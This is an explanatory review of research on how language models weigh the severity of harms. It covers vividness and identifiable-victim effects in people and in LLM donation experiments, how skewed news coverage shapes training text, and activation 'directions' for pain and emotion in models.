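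Ramaswamy and colleagues also recorded when the service displayed a crisis message to people with suicidal thoughts. In a scenario where the person had a specific method in mind, the message appeared in all 16 conversations that left out lab results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. In a scenario where the person had no specific method in mind, it appeared in 7 of 16 conversations without these details and in all 16 with them. Lab results are little help in judging whether someone is in danger of suicide, so neither pattern makes much sense. The message may come from a separate filter rather than the model's own judgement, but a person in crisis would be affected either way.

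### How people respond to vivid wording

Psychologists have had trouble proving that vivid descriptions affect people more than dry ones. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) noted in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that vividness had made messages more persuasive in some experiments, less persuasive in others, and no different in others still. Their own experiments suggested that the result depends on what information comes to mind and how favourable it is.

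*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), a later analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, found that vivid messages changed attitudes and intentions modestly more than plain ones did (d = 0.31 and d = 0.39). Removing outliers reduced these figures to 0.17 and 0.22. Even those may be too high, because the analysis left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. The effect on attitudes was also smaller for negative topics than for positive ones, and harms are a negative topic.

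If people's ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, d = 0.31 would be a shift of 0.31 points. That is less than half the smallest shift that emotional headlines produced in the four models. Models may be more sensitive to wording than people are, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because most of the human experiments measured attitudes to things like products and health advice, and the emotional headlines changed a number as well as the wording.

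Some of the effect people attribute to vivid wording may come from added information. In the combined experiments, personal testimonials changed intentions more than concrete wording did. A testimonial adds a case that the plain message doesn't contain, whereas concrete wording can describe the same facts. Freling and colleagues (2014) cite many studies in which an anecdote outweighed statistics that contradicted it. Giving the anecdote more weight is often a mistake, since the statistics cover more people, but the mistake is in judging how much one case proves and isn't necessarily a response to vivid wording.

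A dramatic description can also make people take a harm less seriously. Birdwell and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluating Chest Pain*, showed doctors one of two videos in which an actress played a patient with chest pain, using the same script but a businesslike manner in one and a histrionic manner in the other. Half the doctors who saw the businesslike patient suspected a heart problem, compared with 13% of those who saw the histrionic one. Perhaps the doctors attributed the histrionic patient's pain to anxiety. In the rating formula, this would make c negative.

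After all the doctors received identical lab results, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought heart disease was. But 93% of those who had seen the businesslike patient wanted further heart tests, compared with 53% of the other group. The study had only 44 doctors in three groups, the third of which read a transcript, so the exact percentages are unreliable. If the lab results corrected the doctors' estimates but not their decisions, the text of an article could likewise correct a model's severity rating after an emotional headline but not its decisions. Asking the model only for a severity rating would not reveal this.

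## One described victim against many counted ones

Charity experiments measure decisions rather than ratings. Researchers usually pay participants a few dollars, describe someone in need, and see how much of the money the participants donate. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a larger group described only by its size. A model with this tendency might prioritise a vivid case over a larger harm, even if it could identify which harm was larger.

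In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw a picture of her. Others read statistics, such as that three million Zambians faced hunger. The first group gave an average of $2.83, and the second $1.17.

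Other participants first read a short lesson about the effect. They gave $1.36 after reading about Rokia and $1.26 after reading the statistics, so the lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut gifts from $2.38 to $1.43.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov compared one sick child with a group of eight in *The identified victim effect* (2005). Identifying the children made people more willing to give only when there was a single child, and people also felt the most distress about that child. *Compassion Fade* points out that the sum needed was the same for one child as for eight, so people favoured the option that saved fewer lives.

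### Failed replications in people

Describing a victim usually adds information, and people may respond to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by giving no personal details. Participants could share $10 with someone who had lost theirs. They gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn that person's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it.

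Larger and later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect. In the first Rokia experiment, the effect size d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers) was roughly 0.9. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) report that Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies, found signs of publication bias, and put the correlation at 0.002.

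Maier and colleagues also ran a large preregistered version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The largest effect within their margin of error is a d of about 0.11.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison with 1,835 participants and an imaginary $5. They found no sign that people gave more to a single identified child. But people didn't give more to eight children than to one either, even though the treatment cost $500,000 in both cases, so each dollar did eight times as much good for the group.

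The first Rokia experiment used real money, and *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) notes that real and hypothetical donations can differ. This difference can't explain why Majumder and colleagues found no effect, because the experiment they repeated also used hypothetical donations.

How much people give is also an unreliable guide to how much they feel. In the first Rokia experiment, gifts differed sharply, but people's ratings of how upset and sympathetic they felt did not differ significantly. By contrast, *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that pictures and descriptions of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate.

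### Sixteen models with five imaginary dollars

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) adapted these experiments for 16 language models and collected 51,955 usable answers. Raiyan told each model to imagine it had earned $5 and to choose how many whole dollars to donate. In the first of ten experiments, the prompt included the passage about Rokia, the statistics, or a variation on one of them. The models chose to donate an average of $4.06 for a described child and $3.79 after statistics, a difference Raiyan reports as a pooled effect of d = 0.22.

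That average covers very different results. Nine models gave more to the child, five gave more after reading statistics, and two gave the full $5 every time. The table shows some of these results, and its last two columns separate the answers by temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Model | Child | Statistics | d overall | d with almost no randomness | d with moderate randomness |
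|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined (no spread) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
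| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Raiyan concludes that instruction tuning strengthens the effect and that models specialised for reasoning reverse it. The reversal was clear overall for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, but only marginal for Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B also reason before they answer, and both strongly favoured the child.

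The most extreme scores are also less reliable. GPT-5.2 favoured the child when run with almost no randomness and the statistics when run with more. GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. Kimi's score, the highest of all, is based on about 35 answers, compared with 130 for most of the others.

Even 130 answers are less evidence than they sound, because each model read the same five passages about a child and five sets of statistics several times. Nearly all the averages at each temperature are exact multiples of 20 cents, which is what would happen if a model gave the same whole-dollar gift every time it saw a given passage. If so, Raiyan has about ten separate answers per model at each temperature, not dozens. With almost no randomness, Claude's figures match a pattern in which one of the five children got $2 and everyone else got $3. If that is what happened, a single passage accounts for Claude's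 whole reversal.

The overall direction of the effect is better supported than the ranking of models. One of the sixteen models, Llama 3 8B Base, rarely answered in the required format. The other fifteen gave the child an average of 43 cents more, with a standard error of about 17 cents if each model counts as one observation. The size of the effect is less certain. Raiyan's own breakdown gives d = 0.24 with almost no randomness and 0.10 with more. Three quarters of the answers come from the setting with more randomness, so the pooled figure of 0.22 may be too high.

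Many answers were also the maximum allowed. Five models gave the full $5 every time they read about a child, so the results don't show how much more they would have given without the limit.

### Whether tuning makes the effect stronger

The most direct evidence about tuning comes from comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Raiyan compares two such pairs. The smaller pair is almost useless, because the 8B base model rarely gave a readable answer and the tuned version always gave $5.

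In the larger pair, tuning barely changed the difference in dollars. Llama 3 70B Base gave the child 86 cents more, and the Instruct version gave 99 cents more. But d rose from 0.47 to 1.38, mostly because the tuned model's answers were less spread out, and d divides the gap by the spread. The tuned model's gap might have been larger without the limit on donations, because it had already given the child the maximum. Tuning clearly made the model more generous in both cases, by about $1.90 for the child and $1.76 after statistics.

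Raiyan also cites the difference between GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which slightly favoured the statistics. Both models are tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of tuning.

### Imitating people

In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan told the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". The results may therefore show the models' predictions of what people would do, rather than what the models would do when advising a charity. The role a model is given can change its choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model shared 22% of its money with another player when given a selfish persona and 49% when given a generous one.

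A model that imitates people would also have learned about the famous experiments. In a later test, Raiyan found that 94.5% of answers correctly described the identifiable victim effect. If the published studies exaggerated the effect, a model could have learned and reproduced the exaggeration. This would explain why models seem to show the effect more strongly than people in the best replications. It would also be a clear case of testimony misleading a judge, since the studies would have misreported how people behave.

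But the models' results differed from the published ones. Kogut and Ritov found that identifying the members of a group made essentially no difference. In Raiyan's version, identifying them raised gifts to eight children by 46 cents, while identifying a single child raised gifts by 26 cents.

The lesson about the effect also changed people's and models' giving differently. People who read it gave less to Rokia and about the same after reading statistics. Models gave the child the same amount as before but gave 18 cents less after reading statistics, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan presents this as a close parallel to the human result, but the models cut their gifts to the opposite group of victims.

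According to the lesson, people seldom react strongly to statistics. This could lead a model that is trying to answer as a person would to give less after reading them. In another experiment, Raiyan told the models that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should be consistent, but the effect remained (d = 0.27). This doesn't show that the models ignored the instruction, because a model that sees only one passage has no other gift to be consistent with.

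### What reasoning prompts changed

Small and colleagues found that people who did arithmetic problems before reading about Rokia gave her less money than people who had first answered questions about their feelings. Raiyan tried something similar by telling models what to think about before answering.

| Instruction | Child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
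| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Thinking about cost-effectiveness removed the gap in the models' giving, mainly because their gifts in response to statistics rose by 40 cents. This is much more encouraging than the result in people, where arithmetic reduced generosity to Rokia without increasing it to anyone else.

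Surprisingly, thinking step by step widened the gap. Raiyan suggests that the models wrote one emotional sentence after another, each reinforcing the last, without checking their reasoning. This explanation is doubtful because the answer format required the donation on the first line and the reasons on the last, so a model that followed it chose an amount before writing any visible reasons. But some models may have reasoned privately first, and others may have ignored the format.

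Another possible explanation is the prompt's wording, since the step-by-step instruction was about "the impact of your donation". Rokia's passage includes a promise that a gift will change her life, while the statistics include nothing about what a gift would do. A model that considered impact carefully might therefore have a good reason to give Rokia more.

The results of the individual experiments are a better guide to reducing the effect than Raiyan's summary table of remedies, which has errors in two entries. The table lists the lesson as reducing d from 0.35 to 0.19, but in the experiment the lesson widened the gap. It also lists arithmetic problems as reducing d from 0.51 to 0.08, but the 0.51 is the difference between gifts to described children after questions about feelings and gifts to described children after arithmetic.

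No one seems to have published a replication of Raiyan's experiments yet, and the companies behind the best-known models have since released newer ones. Models of the same generation differed sharply, which is a reason not to guess how the new ones would behave.

### What the right gift would be

Small and colleagues write that there is no correct amount to give someone in need, so the only possible mistake is inconsistency. But giving different amounts is inconsistent only if the gifts would do equal good. Someone could think Rokia's hunger is no worse than anyone else's and still give her more, because her passage says the money will help. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which found no significant advantage for appeals about one person, also notes that people give more when they think a gift will be effective.

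Raiyan's prompts leave unclear what the money would do. Every version of the Rokia experiment says donations will relieve hunger in Southern Africa and Ethiopia. Rokia's passage then says the money will go to her, in Mali. If all the money goes to the same fund, the gifts should be equal, but a model could reasonably respond as if the money would go to Rokia.

People sometimes give less to a large group because their gift seems small compared with the need, but this is a weak reason. If treating one child costs $500, a $5 gift covers 1% of that cost, or 0.125% of the cost of treating eight children. It does the same amount of good either way, because it pays for one hundredth of a treatment.

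If $500 would treat all eight children, the same $5 would do eight times as much good for the group. Kogut and Ritov's experiment was like this, so favouring the single child was a mistake. Raiyan's comparison of one child and eight doesn't give a total cost.

When Raiyan fully described every child, models gave $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. Equal gifts are right if each child's treatment costs the same. Raiyan calls the result "perfect quantity neglect", but it would be evidence of neglect only if the prompt had said that the same sum would save either one child or all eight.

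Other gaps reflect differences in the harm itself. Raiyan's largest gap between described and statistical victims, more than a dollar, came from an experiment about children in the United States, Moldova and Mali. The described child's life was "in danger", while the statistical victims had "serious, treatable" illnesses. Someone who cared only about severity might well give the described child more.

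Describing the victims seems to have changed the models' ratings a little, as well as their gifts. In the experiment with one or eight children, the models rated their distress on a seven-point scale. Raiyan's analysis implies that identifying the children raised these ratings by about 0.17 points, if its coefficients are in the scale's units. Emotional headlines changed severity ratings considerably more, even though that scale was shorter. Distress is also only a rough proxy for severity.

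### Gifts that fall as numbers rise

A gap between a described child and a set of statistics is therefore weak evidence of how badly a model judges severity. The results of the reasoning prompts are more useful because interpreting them doesn't require knowing the right gift. The passages and the harms stayed the same across prompts, but the child's advantage ranged from 42 cents to minus 8 cents. A judge with a settled view of what each group's suffering was worth would probably have changed its gifts less. However, the prompts also specified which considerations to focus on, so some change was reasonable.

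In a second result that holds up, models gave $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight when the passage described none of the children. The passages are nearly identical apart from the number, so neither vivid details nor extra facts can explain the difference. Equal gifts would make sense if the cost of helping rises with the number of children, and larger gifts to the group would make sense if it doesn't. Giving the group less is hard to justify, though the difference is only 20 cents.

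Raiyan also tested much larger numbers to look for psychophysical numbing, in which each additional victim matters less than the one before. Models gave $3.29 for one hungry child and $2.38 for three million. This goes beyond numbing, which would still have led them to give a little more for three million children than for one.

The single child in this experiment had a name, Amara, and an age, while the larger groups were described only by their size. Some of the fall may therefore be another identifiable victim effect. But the average gift across all six group sizes was about $2.86, so if each size had the same number of trials, the four sizes between one and three million averaged about $2.88. Naming Amara can't explain the drop from those middle groups, where nobody had a name, to the group of three million, which accounts for around 50 cents of the 91-cent fall.

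The number of victims accounted for only 6% of the variation in gifts. Llama 3 70B's gifts fell steeply as the number rose, while those of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B did not change with it at all. By the standard of scope sensitivity, both patterns are failures as judgments of how much harm there is, but less clearly so as decisions about how much to donate, because a donor might reasonably doubt that $5 would reach anyone in a crisis affecting three million people.

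The choice between Rokia and a general fund has the same limitation. When models could split their $5, they gave Rokia an average of $2.47 and the fund for millions of people $1.28, and kept the rest. The prompt included both options, so the difference isn't due to the larger group being left out. But the prompt didn't say how much good a dollar would do for either recipient, and a donor who trusted one named project more than a general fund might split the money the same way.

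A cleaner test would ask how bad each situation is, with no donation involved. The nearest recent evidence concerns money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. For the nine models with further training after the base stage, the ratings followed a curve of this form:

strength of feeling = k × amount^ρ

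k sets the scale, and ρ determines how quickly feeling grows with the amount. If ρ were 1, winning £12 would feel sixty times as good as winning 20p. When models rated one amount at a time, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.37, the larger win feels about 4.5 times as good, and at 0.01 the two feel almost the same.

This may be sensible for money, since winning sixty times as much needn't be sixty times as pleasant. But the thousandth person to die loses as much as the first. If a model's severity ratings grew with the number of deaths raised to the power ρ = 0.37, it would rate a famine as only about 13 times as bad as one that killed a thousandth as many people.

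## What training text leaves inside a model

People do not write about deaths in proportion to how many there are, so a model learns about harms from a skewed sample. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found reports of 278 deaths from homicide and 111 from disease in 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper, although disease was killing about 92 times as many Americans as homicide. They found no reports of deaths from diabetes or breast cancer, which together killed about 70,000 people a year. In a 1979 study quoted in *Charting Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases.

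News coverage of deaths is still skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's share of coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths. Anyone who estimated death tolls from that coverage would overestimate homicides relative to heart disease by a factor of more than 400.

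The tone of the coverage differs as well as the amount. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, Calvin Isch analysed 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020 and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 for every death from terrorism. Articles about chronic disease were also more neutral. This makes vividness a weaker clue to severity, because someone who dies of heart disease at forty loses about as much life as someone murdered at forty. Some of the difference in tone may be anger at the killer, which is reasonable but is little evidence of how much the victim lost.

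These counts mostly affect how common a harm seems, not how bad it seems for one person. A model could greatly overestimate the number of murders and still judge correctly how bad a single murder is. But a city choosing between a heart clinic and a policing programme needs to know both how common and how severe each harm is. When people seldom write about a harm, a model also has fewer accounts from which to learn its severity.

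Skewed reporting doesn't always skew people's judgement. Becker (2024) describes a reanalysis by Pachur, who found that people's errors about causes of death did not depend on how dramatic the causes were. Pachur thinks that deaths among people they know matter more. In the 1978 study, the number of people a cause killed correlated more strongly with whether people knew someone who had died of it (0.82) than with the newspaper's count (0.33). A model has no friends or relatives whose deaths it could count, but its training text includes mortality tables, which are a better guide than either. It may not draw on them unless someone asks for numbers.

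### Harms without testimony

John Owens could describe being shot in Detroit because he survived. When the worst cases of a harm are also the deadliest, survivors' accounts make it look milder than it was. Suppose ten people catch a disease, and its severity is 9 out of 10 for five of them and 5 for the others. The average severity is 7. If four of the five worst-affected people die before they can write about it, the average among the remaining six is (9 + 5 × 5) / 6, or about 5.7.

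People who cannot write, or whose writing nobody publishes, are missing from training text for a different reason, and researchers can partly fix this by surveying them. The disability-weight surveys reached many people with no schooling, but they asked about imaginary patients, so researchers learned little about the respondents' own illnesses.

Infants and animals can't describe their pain, so everything people write about it comes from observers, who infer it from signs such as crying, flinching or refusing food. Observers tend to underestimate pain even in adults' faces, and researchers know this only because the adults can say how much it hurt. Newborns and fish can't provide that check. Fish also have bodies less like ours, so it is much less safe to infer what they feel from what we would feel.

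There is little direct evidence that models reproduce these gaps. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that two models' internal signal for harmful requests weakens in languages with less available text. The researchers trained their detector only on English, so it may miss how the models represent harmful requests in other languages. Requests for dangerous help are also very different from accounts of suffering.

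Models predicted life satisfaction too close to average in the least satisfied countries. Missing testimony might also be the cause here, but a general tendency to avoid extremes would explain the errors just as well.

### Fine-tuning models on passages about animals

Since animals leave no testimony, a model's view of harm to them depends heavily on how people write about it. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of such writing one at a time. For each feature they used 100 pairs of short passages on subjects such as slaughter, laboratory animals and pets, with the feature present in only one passage of each pair.

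They trained two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, separately on the 100 passages with each feature and the 100 without it. They repeated this with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 200 trained models. They then tested each one on 50 questions with two prewritten answers. One answer favoured the animals, and the other acknowledged their welfare but reached a different conclusion. The score was:

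preference = average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer

Before this training, Llama scored 0.774, meaning it gave a typical token in the pro-welfare answer about 2.2 times the probability of a typical token in the other answer (e^0.774 ≈ 2.2). The table shows the score after training on passages with a feature minus the score after training on passages without it.

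| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Story structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
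| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Emotion words and story structure strengthened the pro-welfare stance, at least in Llama, but concrete detail weakened it in both models, even though all three can make writing vivid. According to Brazilek and Dunn, this is because models learn a position only when the text asserts one, so they learn only the scene from a description.

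Their sample passage suggests a simpler explanation for the result on concrete detail. It describes the cold steel a rescuer touches and the scrape of a trapped animal's claws, but no injury or pain. Details like these might distract from the animal's welfare, whereas concrete details of a wound might not.

The result for certainty is odd, because the only real difference in the sample pair is whether sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is in a ventilation shaft or merely suggest it, which has nothing to do with whether its suffering matters. A model trained on confident sentences might prefer the confident answer on any subject, and the pro-welfare answers in the test tended to be more direct, while the others made more concessions. This could also explain the result for hedging.

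The positive figures don't always mean that training made a model more favourable to animals. Before training, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score fell to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.485 after training on passages without them, so the emotional passages weakened its stance less. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised the score above its starting point, to 0.891.

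Severe depictions had about the same effect in both models, and this result is the most relevant to severity. In the sample pair, one animal is bleeding and struggling to breathe while the other rests calmly, so the facts differ as well as the wording. But the test measured how strongly a model favored animals in general, not how bad it rated any injury. A model could favor animals every time and still be unable to tell a scratch from a broken leg.

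The results were repeatable across five seeds, but all five used the same passages and questions, so other passages might not produce them. The models are also tiny by current standards. Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and the paper advises people writing about animal welfare to assert their position. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the score counts any move towards the pro-welfare answer as an improvement, even if the passages give no good reason for it. If the effect holds for larger models, they could give more weight to harms with confident advocates than to equally severe harms with none.

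### Finding a direction for pain

Researchers can also look in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, for traces of what it has learned about pain. *The Pain Axis* describes how to find a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes sentences about pain from other sentences. The researchers wrote 100 sentences describing pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure as well as physical pain. Another 100 described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts.

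They fed the sentences to 25 models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each model, they calculated:

pain direction = average activation for pain sentences − average activation for control sentences

Suppose a model represented each sentence with only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for pain sentences and (1, 2) for controls. Subtracting the averages would give a direction of (4, 0), so only the first number would count. A new sentence at (4, 7) would look painful, and one at (1, 7) would not. The researchers also removed from the direction the main ways the control sentences differed from one another, since those differences had nothing to do with pain.

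A random pain sentence scored higher than a random control sentence 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, when neither had been used to compute the direction. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, so models seem to acquire this direction while learning to predict text. In the donation experiments, by contrast, further training made a large Llama model much more generous.

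How distinct pain is from fear in these models depends on how the pain direction is calculated. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the fear sentences, along with the other controls, which makes the two directions less similar. This gave a similarity of 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When they measured both against neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58, and the similarity between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. So pain has a good deal in common with other bad states but is also partly distinct from them.

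The researchers also tested sentences about injuries that explicitly did not hurt. These scored well below the pain sentences in every model, but above the other controls. The models tended to continue them by writing that the person felt "nothing", though "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after an ordinary control sentence. The direction seems to track mostly pain and, to a lesser extent, injury.

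Much of this is possible without a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Averaging the numbers for the words in a sentence, which ignores their order, scored a pain sentence above a control 85% to 88% of the time. The overlap with fear also changed with the calculation in the same way.

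The language models still did better, especially at telling pain from intense pleasure. But nobody thinks a table of word associations is acquainted with pain, so passing most of the separation test isn't good evidence of acquaintance. Barenholtz adds that this doesn't show that models lack such states.

### Harm to the model and harm to the user

Word associations are a much worse explanation for whose pain the direction tracks. *The Pain Axis* also measured 420 short conversations in which a user mistreated the model, described their own suffering, or discussed something neutral. The table shows average scores, where 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

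| Direction | User mistreats the model | User is suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The gap between the two pain scores is 1.03. With static word embeddings it ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, so word associations alone don't explain a gap this large.

The pain direction would be a very poor measure of how much a user is suffering. Conversations about a user's migraine, broken arm or kidney stone scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 types of conversation and below casual chat. The directions for fear and negative emotion would be better measures, since they at least rise when a user is suffering.

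It is less clear that the pain direction represents harm to the model itself. The conversations involving mistreatment mostly contained insults, rejection and pressure, while those involving suffering were mostly about grief, abuse and illness, so they differed in more than who was harmed. Insults that users aimed at themselves still produced about half of the rise above neutral conversations. The researchers also took their measurements just before the model replied, so the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next.

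*All Quiet on the Neural Front* found that whether harm to the model scores higher than harm to other people depends on the layer, one of the steps in which a model processes text. The researchers computed a separate pain direction for each layer. Harm to the model scored higher in some early and middle layers. From the middle onwards, harm to a coworker or the user scored higher in most layers, including the last layer of every model. This test used only 20 sentences, but it is a good reason not to treat the higher scores for harm to the model as a settled finding.

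### Whether activations reflect degrees of harm

A direction in a model's activations can separate pain from other things without measuring how bad each pain is. Suppose a stubbed toe scores 5.1 on the pain direction, a cluster headache scores 5.2, and every control sentence scores 1. The scores would separate pain from the controls perfectly but would not show how much worse the headache is. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes small detectors that read a model's activations to spot harmful content. They have the same limitation because they give yes-or-no labels, and the paper acknowledges that real uses may need finer-grained scores.

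The closest evidence on degrees of harm comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were and, to a lesser extent, in how intense they were. For 45 emotions that people had also rated, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

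Word associations can explain part of this too. The story prompt banned the emotion's name and synonyms, but a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife still contains many words associated with despair. Using similar stories about twelve emotions, Barenholtz found that static embeddings identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% by guessing.

A better test changes a number and keeps the words the same. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and varied only the dose. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that activation along the "afraid" direction rose and activation along the "calm" direction fell as the dose became dangerous. In another version, the user felt great and wanted more pills.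 Activation along the "terrified" direction was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, mostly in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

This is good evidence that a model can register how dangerous something is even when the wording is cheerful. The 8,000 mg message describes a grave harm calmly, like the asthma cases that a health chatbot underrated. Static embeddings can't easily explain the result either, because the words barely change.

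The test measures danger, not suffering. The rise shows at most that the model ranks the doses correctly, not that it can tell how much worse one dose is than another. It may also partly reflect the worried tone the model is about to adopt, because the researchers took the main measurement just before the reply.

Calling these patterns emotions doesn't show how well they measure harm. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that sorting situations and shaping replies is only a small part of what emotions do in living things. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply that the model feels anything. Its activations could still closely match sufferers' ratings without any feeling, and having feelings wouldn't guarantee a close match.

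No published study seems to compare a model's activations with sufferers' own ratings across many harms. Researchers could adapt the Tylenol test by describing a headache attack in the same words each time and changing only how long it lasts, from 15 minutes to three hours. They could then keep the duration fixed and compare descriptions with and without Thomas's comparison to a knife turning in the eye, stating the intensity of the pain in both. If adding the comparison changed the activations more than the longer duration did, the model would probably be giving too much weight to vividness. The researchers would also have to check that the model uses those activations when it rates harms, because it may contain the right information and still give the wrong answer.
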